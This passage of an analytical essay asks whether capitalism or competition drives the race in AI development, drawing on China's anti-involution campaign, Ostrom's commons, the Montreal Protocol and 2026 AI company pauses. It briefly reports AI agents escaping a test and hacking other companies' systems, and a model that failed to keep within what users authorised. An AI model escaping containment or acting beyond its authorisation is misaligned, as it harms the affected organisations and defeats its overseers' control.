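The order of events partly supports the critics' view that Moscow merely reacted. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, and it was the first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. But this doesn't show that only the United States had its own reasons to build such weapons. Biological weapons are the best test, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme just after the United States had closed its own. Thompson's critics couldn't have known this in 1982, because Moscow was still denying that the programme existed. The expansion fits Thompson's picture of two military establishments, each with its own momentum, better than it fits the critics' view.

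### China's plans and its private companies

China has a ruling Communist party and some of the most competitive markets in the world. Lovely's critic said that state priorities, such as security and strategic competition, mainly drive China's AI industry. Lovely replied that he had seen claims that the party cared less about general AI than about narrower uses that could help it hold on to power, such as facial recognition.

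Official plans support both of them to some extent. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which frames AI development as a race. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on putting existing kinds of AI to use, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Neither plan requires anyone to build a superintelligence.

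Private businessmen have talked about that more openly. Liang Wenfeng founded the AI company DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund and has said that its goal is artificial general intelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that general intelligence was only a starting point and the final aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself. This is modest evidence for the capitalism thesis, since the boldest ambitions in a country with a powerful state have come from its companies. The evidence would be stronger if Liang seemed mainly interested in money, but he said in 2024 that DeepSeek wasn't seeking a quick profit, and he appears to care more about research.

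These companies also compete with one another as fiercely as any in America. In May 2024, DeepSeek offered a new model at a very low price. Within weeks, ByteDance and Alibaba cut some of their prices by more than 90 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. China is therefore a test of whether a government with nearly unlimited legal power over its companies can stop them from competing in ways it dislikes, rather than an example of AI development without capitalism.

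### The campaign against "involution"

The Chinese word *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", originally described farming in which people worked ever harder on the same land without becoming better off. Around 2020, students and office workers began to use it for contests in which everybody puts in longer hours and nobody gets ahead, which are in effect multipolar traps. The party adopted the word in 2024 for firms that ruin one another with price cuts, and in 2025 it launched a national campaign against the practice.

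Cars were the most visible case. In May 2025, the carmaker BYD cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34 percent, and several competitors followed. Carmakers were also saving cash by paying suppliers months late. In June, under government pressure, 17 carmakers promised to pay within 60 days. A revised competition law took effect in October. Among other things, it bars online platforms from making merchants sell below cost. The party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 repeated the aim of curbing involution.

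The party was fighting the ambitions of local officials as well as private greed. Officials had helped to cause the glut by giving cheap land and loans to the same fashionable industries as everyone else, because they wanted growth, jobs and tax revenue for their own districts. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Officials who compete for promotion on their districts' results are in the same position as the managers whom the ministry put in charge of Alexander's lake. They own none of the factories, but each still does better by adding to the surplus. A Marxist can fairly say that bringing back markets also brought back the coercive laws of competition, but this doesn't explain why provincial governments behaved as they did.

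Even China's government, which can give orders to all the rival firms, has found it hard to stop price wars. Price cuts hurt the firms, but buyers like them. In 2025, makers of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, discussed jointly buying and closing surplus factories, which would have ended their price war but also created a cartel. In January 2026, the market regulator warned them not to agree on prices, output or market shares. Officials want firms to restrain competition enough to stay healthy but not enough to exploit their customers, and nobody has a simple rule for how much restraint that is.

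The campaign has reached AI, but there the party is complaining about waste. In late August 2025, an official of the state planning agency promised to prevent "disorderly competition" and told provinces to build on their own strengths rather than copy each other. The officials objected to thirty provinces building the same data centres, but they still wanted the country as a whole to move fast. The State Council had published its AI adoption targets a few days earlier.

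## How often such traps hold, and how some were ended

Even China's government has struggled to stop price wars, but in many other places rivals hold back without being ordered to. Some of Alexander's critics think such restraint is normal. If they are right, the capitalism thesis and the competition thesis are both overstated, because most competition leaves people some room to be decent and many traps can be escaped. Nobody has counted how many traps hold, so the critics rely on examples and on faults in Alexander's assumptions.

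### Repeated dealings, scruples and contracts

The Nintil essay that objected to Alexander's pessimism goes through his fourteen traps one by one. It argues that people rarely face a prisoner's dilemma only once, and that repetition makes cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that as soon as one fish farmer switches off his filter, all the others will switch theirs off for good. If Steve cheats, he earns $999 that month and nothing afterwards, instead of $700 every month. If he values each month's income at a fraction δ of the previous month's, keeping his filter on is worth $700/(1 − δ). That is more than $999 whenever δ is above about 0.3, so even a very impatient farmer would keep his filter on.

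With a thousand farms, though, the threat is hard to believe. The others would each give up $699 a month to punish Steve, who costs each of them $1. They would do better to ignore him, and if he expects that, he will cheat.

The essay also claims that people need to be only 5 percent less selfish than Alexander assumes to change the outcome. That wouldn't be enough in the lake example. If Steve values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, the $999 he costs the others counts as about $50 to him, far less than the $299 he gains. He would have to value their dollars at 30 cents for their loss to outweigh his gain. A little concern has more effect when the harm is enormous. Someone who believed in the risk and cared even slightly about strangers wouldn't endanger eight billion lives for a bigger market share.

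The essay's best solution is a contract that takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign it. Mike profited by staying out of Steve's Filter Pact, but his refusal would cancel this contract for everyone, so he would earn nothing by staying out and $700 by signing. Once everybody has signed, a court fines anyone who cheats. A stubborn farmer might still demand payment for his signature, and the court would then have to decide whether he ever had a right to pollute.

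This could work, but it relies on a court, so it fits the competition thesis and offers little help to rival governments.

Rivals can also stop competing by merging. The essay quotes Peter Thiel's account of PayPal, where many people worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com until the two companies, fearing a financial crash, merged in 2000. It also praises makers of cathode-ray tubes for agreeing to shrink a dying industry in an orderly way. But agreements between rivals can hurt customers. In 2012 the European Commission fined tube makers nearly €1.5 billion for fixing prices and sharing out markets.

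Alexander compares markets with evolution, but the essay argues that people, unlike natural selection, can see trouble coming and could, for example, try to deflect an approaching asteroid. The essay cites research that found no race to the bottom between countries over air pollution, although another study found that some countries weakened job protection to attract foreign investment. The essay acknowledges that it has no solution for competing digital minds or a badly designed superintelligence, and suggests that we are mostly safe until one of them arrives.

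### Near-perfect competition is rare

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, answers Alexander's list with counterexamples: most countries spend a moderate share of their income on defence, most people die of something other than cancer, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike.

Mowshowitz explains this by arguing that Alexander's conclusions need something close to perfect competition. In economics, that is a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete information and no transport costs. Prices then fall to the cost of making one more unit, so a firm that spends anything extra on kindness loses money. In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts that such a market would destroy everything of value except what firms compete on. Since plenty of value remains, he concludes that real competition must be imperfect.

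Mowshowitz's *Imperfect Competition* (2019) gives the example of a packet of butter that cost $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 at three New York supermarkets a few blocks apart. Customers don't compare every price or walk to another shop for each item, so the most expensive shop survives. A reader objected that Mowshowitz was treating a seller's power to overcharge as a good thing. He replied that inefficiency is usually bad for a market, but can preserve things that a fully efficient market would eliminate. Both may be right, since the extra $1.30 could go towards better wages or simply to the owner.

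This is a good answer to the prediction that competition will consume everything, but a weaker one to the trap itself, which requires only that each participant gain by cheating. The fish farmers have plenty of slack when they all filter, yet each would still make more money by polluting. New York garages passed more dirty cars when they had even one competitor nearby. If a single sacrifice, such as skipping a safety test, could be fatal, a company would not make up for it by keeping its other values.

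Mowshowitz also describes "super-perfect" competition, which is harsher than perfect competition. Firms spend heavily to enter a market because each hopes to dominate it later, but too many make the same bet, and none can leave without losing what it has spent. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. AI companies that spend billions in the hope of dominating a future market look more like these firms than like supermarkets, though their products aren't identical.

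Mowshowitz thinks expecting ruthless competition can help cause it. If two players know they will meet exactly ten times, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in the tenth round. Nothing they do in the ninth can affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. Similarly, a developer who is sure its rivals will eventually drop every precaution has a reason to drop its own now. His optimism does not extend to very powerful AI. He says people's habit of resisting such pressures "won't cut it against an AGI".

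### What the Malthusian trap describes

Alexander's island of rats follows a pattern that Thomas Malthus described in 1798. If a population keeps multiplying while its food supply grows only by steady additions, the population eventually reaches the limit of its food, and misery stops further growth. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, calls this logic inescapable but says all of its premises are at least a little wrong.

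The most important mistake is to assume that populations had enough time to reach their limit. Farming is at most about 20,000 years old, and it reached Britain about 6,500 years ago. World population rose more or less throughout that time without levelling off. New farming methods, trade, mills and draught animals kept creating what Devereaux calls "headroom", and populations grew too slowly to use it all up. For example, if a better plough raises a region's harvest by 20 percent and its population grows by 0.1 percent a year, the population takes about 180 years to absorb the gain. A plague, an invasion or another invention may well come before then.

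Malthus's account fits some real events. Wages in Europe were under pressure before the Black Death and often rose after it, when there were fewer workers. But trade routes and an unfamiliar germ probably did more than hunger to cause the plague. Two societies at the limit of their food supply can also have very different living standards. Devereaux imagines two people who each eat 3,000 calories a day, one in a thatched mud hut and the other under a tiled roof with clean water from an aqueduct.

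Malthus also assumed that rapid population growth would continue, but birth rates have fallen as societies have become richer. Devereaux expects world population to peak at about 10.5 billion, a number that farmers can already feed.

This history shows that a trap can be real but so slow that other events determine the outcome. It doesn't directly refute Alexander, who presents the rats as a theoretical extreme.

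### A shared pasture in the Alps

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics, studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that many people share. Scholars had often assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless it was divided into private property or controlled by a government. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined communities that had made and enforced their own rules, and compared them with others that turned violent or ruined their resource.

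She found no single set of rules that worked everywhere, but the lasting systems tended to meet eight conditions:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
4. The monitors are users, or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
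6. People can settle disputes cheaply.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups within bigger ones.

One of her examples is Törbel, a Swiss village where families own their fields privately but share the summer pasture in the mountains. Each family would gain by sending up another cow, but all the families would share the damage to the grass. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to control the pasture, forests and waste land. Only citizens could use them, and outsiders who bought land in the village didn't automatically get that right.

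A rule from 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed during the winter. Villagers counted the cows at the start of the summer, and each family's share of the cheese depended on the count. The local official who fined rule-breakers kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them.

A similar system might work on Alexander's lake without a king. The farmers could elect an inspector who has a one-in-ten chance of visiting each farm in any month. Cheating gains Steve $299 a month, and a $3,000 fine would cost him $300 a month on average. The inspector would keep $1,500 for each cheat he caught. If nobody cheated, he would need a wage, but $3,000 a month would cost each farmer only $3. The farmers would still need a way to make Steve pay the fine, such as the power to exclude him from the lake.

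Later research mostly supports Ostrom. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found good evidence for her conditions. This doesn't tell us how often people meet them, because Ostrom chose her cases for what they could teach rather than at random. Törbel's villagers also made the rules themselves and would suffer if the rules failed, an advantage that most people near an AI race lack.

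### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a much larger problem than overgrazing. Manufacturers in capitalist and socialist countries used these cheap, stable gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. A firm that stopped using CFCs would pay the whole cost of the change but receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

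CFC producers resisted limits for more than a decade. DuPont, the largest, questioned the science and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new US regulation began to look unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, American producers supported an international limit, partly because they feared that their own government would restrict them but not their foreign rivals. DuPont also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could hope to charge more for the replacements.

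The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Later amendments imposed a near-total ban on those countries by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them. China and India joined after governments agreed to create the fund.

The treaty also restricted trade. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, then stopped selling to them, and agreed to ban imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member made staying out more costly for the rest, and a company could gain little by moving its factory to a country that hadn't joined. This worked without any authority above the governments, so Schmachtenberger goes too far when he says that nobody can enforce an agreement between states.

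Soviet planners defended their factories much as DuPont had. The treaty let the Soviet Union finish plants already in its five-year plan. After the country broke up, Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and smugglers sold Russian CFCs in the West. Foreign governments helped pay to close Russia's plants in 2000.

Some privately owned businesses also cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using the gas because it was cheap. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Despite these breaches, countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls.

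But this trap was easier to escape than the fish farmers', because the American government had good reason to act whatever other countries did, even though individual firms were trapped. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

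### How AI compares

Törbel and the Montreal Protocol had several advantages in common.

| | Törbel | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few or known actors** | A closed list of families | A small number of producers | A few leading developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| **Visible breaches** | Anyone can count cows | Scientists can detect the gas in the air | Data centres are visible, but careless work inside them may not be |
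| **Penalties** | Fines | Loss of trade | Possible loss of access to chips |
| **Tolerable cost** | Fewer cows | Different chemicals | Giving up part of a potentially huge prize |

The small number of actors is the best reason for hope. Training the most advanced systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that print them. Governments could therefore watch a few suppliers, as they watched CFC producers. This advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.

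Breaches would be harder to see. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they could not tell from either whether a company had skipped a test or ignored an alarming result. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty for years, partly because nobody had a right to inspect its laboratories. An AI treaty would need inspectors inside the companies, and governments might refuse because those companies also work for their armed forces.

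Withholding chips from a country could work like the Montreal trade penalties, but only if that country can't make enough of its own. It also gives the country a strong reason to learn how to make them.

The biggest difference is probably how much a company loses by holding back. DuPont could sell another gas, but a company that gives up a more capable AI may have nothing equally valuable to offer. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be an AI system that is almost as useful and that outsiders can confirm is safe. Research that produced one would make agreement much easier. Governments could also measure the ozone hole while there was still time to repair the damage, and there may be no such warning with AI.

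### Two replies to the optimists

Alexander can accept nearly all of this history, because he never claimed that traps always close. He named four restraints that keep them from closing and argued that technology would weaken each one. Devereaux's farmers, whose population grew slowly, needed about 180 years to use up a 20 percent gain in the harvest. Digital minds that doubled in number every day would use up a 20 percent gain in computing power in about six hours. That would leave people little time to invent new rules, whereas Törbel's villagers had centuries to improve theirs. A long record of escapes is also weaker evidence about a trap that people can fall into only once.

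Socialists reply that firms keep working to undo the rules that bind them. English mill owners used complicated shift schedules to get round the Factory Acts. In 1933 the US Congress separated ordinary banking from most investment banking, and banks lobbied against the barriers for decades until Congress repealed the main ones in 1999. On this view, each escape from a trap is temporary as long as the people who gain from breaking the rule also have the money to change it.

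CFCs are a partial exception. Once chemical companies had invested in substitutes, they wanted their governments to stop the smugglers who were undercutting them. So a rule may last longer if some powerful firms profit from it. A socialist could fairly answer that this makes public safety depend on whether a profitable substitute exists, and that DuPont saw little reason to look for one in 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely.

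## What AI companies did and said, 2023 to 2026

Each explanation of reckless AI development implies different behavior from AI companies. If they are in a multipolar trap, a company that slows down alone will lose ground, so one that wants to slow down will either keep pace with its rivals or ask for a rule that binds them too. If profit is the main cause, companies will abandon restraint wherever a lot of money is at stake, even when no rival is close. If the choices of particular people matter most, companies in similar positions will behave differently.

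These predictions overlap in practice, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses customers and investors. The most useful evidence comes from companies that did hold back, since we can look for what they lost by doing so. A company that never slows down is weaker evidence, because it may be unable to slow down or may not want to.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy on the precautions to take before developing or releasing a powerful model. Both policies now take account of what rivals do.

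In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to stay more protective than that developer.

In a race to the bottom, a company that kept OpenAI's promise would lower its safety standards in response to a careless rival, but keep them above the rival's. Two companies with the same clause could therefore never force each other's standards down, though a third company without the clause could cause both to lower theirs.

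In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't yet make them safe. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed lower standards if a rival was already creating serious risk, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to that risk. This reasoning holds only for some dangers. If one company's chatbot already explains how to make a weapon, a second chatbot that does so adds little danger. But if two careless developers each have a separate 10 percent chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent.

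In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop from version 3.0 of its policy. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The condition that a company must be ahead before it pauses supports the competition thesis, because a company that cared only about profit would have reason to carry on even when it was far ahead. But the promise doesn't require the company to do anything until it is ahead.

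### What it cost to hold back

In the same month, Anthropic had a lead with a new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and it held back the general release until June. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked into other companies' systems. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and more pauses followed at both companies.

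| 2026 | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| **February to June** | Anthropic | General release of Mythos |
| **August** | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| **August** | Anthropic | Its riskier kinds of training, for several weeks |
| **September** | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models |
| **October** | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
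| **November to January** | Anthropic | Training of its next generation of models |

The August and September entries come from the companies' own statements. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised.

It is hard to tell whether the pauses hurt OpenAI's business, because a training run earns nothing until the finished model goes on sale. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google would probably have released them anyway, so the releases show that OpenAI couldn't count on others to match its restraint, but not that it lost customers.

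Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Investors still put in $81.3 billion when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the listing the largest stock-market debut in history.

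Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protect it better against theft. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning. This is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day, so funds that track the index had to buy the shares, and because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. But investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

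Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The testing organisation METR estimates that the length of software task an AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 27 percent in six weeks, so a rival that started level and kept training through the delay could pull ahead by roughly that much. Anthropic probably lost less than this, because its smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News.

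Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't verify the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company kept releasing products while it talked about slowing down. Other changes seem to require a bigger sacrifice from the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior people.

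These pauses suggest that the leading companies have some slack, as Mowshowitz would expect. They are weaker evidence of whether one company could slow down for long. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but no company has tried to wait that long by itself.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

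Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic says it would accept the longer wait if its rivals had to accept it too, which is the position the 26 Staffordshire potteries took on child labour. The difference between the two waiting periods gives a rough idea of how much rivalry limits Anthropic's caution.

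There are good reasons to be suspicious when a leading AI company asks for a law that makes every company wait equally long. The leader would stay in front, so it would lose less from the law than it appears to. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. A company also risks little by asking for a law that Congress may never pass.

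Many of the industry's employees want the option of a joint slowdown. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026), but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

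Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter soon had 1,224 signers and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signers said that competitive pressure prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios calls this the classic prisoner's dilemma, but the companies describe something closer to an assurance game, since Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

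A company that planned to cheat would say this too. Letting inspectors in is better evidence, and Amodei made it the first step of his September plan. Outside evaluators would work within each company with nearly the same access as employees, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. However, Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Competition can therefore weaken the inspections that would make it safe for companies to stop racing.

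In an earlier dispute, employees of competing companies had tried to build trust directly by signing an open letter. Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take it up. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the staff as complaining that officials were using each company's fear that the other would give in. The signers thought this could work only while "none of us know where the others stand", which makes the dispute another assurance game. Anthropic also refused terms that its competitors were willing to discuss, which supports the view that people in similar positions can choose differently.

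### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan

Jacob Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. Coxon left before his stock options vested, giving up a potentially large sum.

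Writing in the Indian Express, the researchers Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa interpret Coxon's account as describing a race in which each company can believe it is acting responsibly even though the race as a whole is irresponsible. The two laboratories that wanted a benevolent Gardener were in this position. Coxon's choice shows that an individual can refuse to take part, but Anthropic could hire someone else.

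Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and that companies needed to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. After the embedded evaluators, his plan calls for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then for governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

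He endorses parts of all three explanations. In September he wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He also thinks competition can make companies safer, through what he calls a race to the top. For example, when a job candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

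This is plausible for practices that candidates can see. Competition makes garages please drivers, and it can make AI companies please the engineers they want to hire. It gives the companies less reason to be careful about anything engineers don't know about before they join. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for a company at the front, and that having such a lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

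### Who refused, and what governments did

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's first essay. Their support committed them to little. Constantin reports that in late November, the day before Amodei published his second essay, Google DeepMind attributed the latest jump in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement.

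Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia refused to back a slowdown. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need one, while pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta faces most of the same rivals as Anthropic, so his refusal is some evidence that leaders' beliefs matter. Nvidia sells chips to many competing AI developers and can profit whichever of them wins. A competitive trap among those developers therefore doesn't explain why Huang would oppose a joint slowdown, but the prospect of lower chip sales might.

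President Trump also rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But at the end of September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and Gan expects it to have little effect on speed.

The companies have since asked for more than the accord provided. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models before training them or using them internally, submit them to outside tests, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI could take over the work of improving AI. UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. A few hours after he published the essay, Altman and OpenAI's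 president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing, but Congress has not passed such a law.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. He therefore wants to pace AI development while restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

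His own estimate leaves some room to slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that he puts the leading American companies no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases. If American companies had to delay each new generation of models by 90 days and Chinese developers didn't, two generations would use up a six-month lead. A 12-month lead would last six generations with 60-day delays. These are the worst cases, because American companies could do other useful work during the delays, and chip restrictions might slow their Chinese rivals.

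Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and much else. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of those things mattered. Amodei himself warns that people could lose control of AI, and the more likely that is, the less either country gains by finishing first.

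China's government has shown little sign of joining a slowdown on these terms, even though its published plans focus on putting existing AI to use. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The chip restrictions make that reading easy to believe, so measures meant to protect an American slowdown may reduce the trust an international slowdown would need.

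Rivalry between states supports the view that competition itself is the problem, rather than the market economy, but companies that profit from moving fast have an incentive to exaggerate the foreign threat.

### Whether competition law forbids a pause

Even companies that trusted one another might not be legally free to agree to a pause. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any excuse. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might see a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

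The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. It is low if each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, because there is no agreement, and much higher if they sign a pact to stop. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. This would be easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

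An effective pause needs firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, and Felstead observes that these same features would help to prove in court that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Arguing that the agreement was for safety might not protect them. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that competing on price would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court's reason was that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

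So far, antitrust law has probably discouraged agreements between AI companies more than it has blocked them, since the companies have not announced a binding pact for a court to examine. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their own guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to order developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary price-fixing.

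A critic of capitalism can fairly point out that the obstacle comes from rules designed to keep markets competitive. The economic system makes this trap harder to escape. But Congress could remove the obstacle while leaving every AI company in private hands, a remedy closer to the competition thesis.

### What experts say the cause is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their answers. Competitive dynamics tied with two other risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

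The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they put it at 7 percent. That is a drop of nearly three-fifths, compared with a little over two-fifths for the two risks that competitive dynamics tied with. The experts may think a race is easier to slow than dangerous capabilities are to control, but Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones.

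The ranking can't show whether capitalism or competition is to blame, because the question described the risk as competition "by AI developers or state-like actors" for "strategic or economic advantage". Someone who worried only about profit-seeking companies and someone who worried only about armies could have given it the same score. The experts also scored only the risks they knew well. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most popular choices, while the concentration of power came second.

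Saeri and colleagues give two explanations for a lack of caution. A developer that slows down bears the disadvantages, such as falling behind, while society gets most of the benefit. Developers can also leave much of the harm to users and the public. Apart from the disadvantage of falling behind, these incentives don't require a rival.

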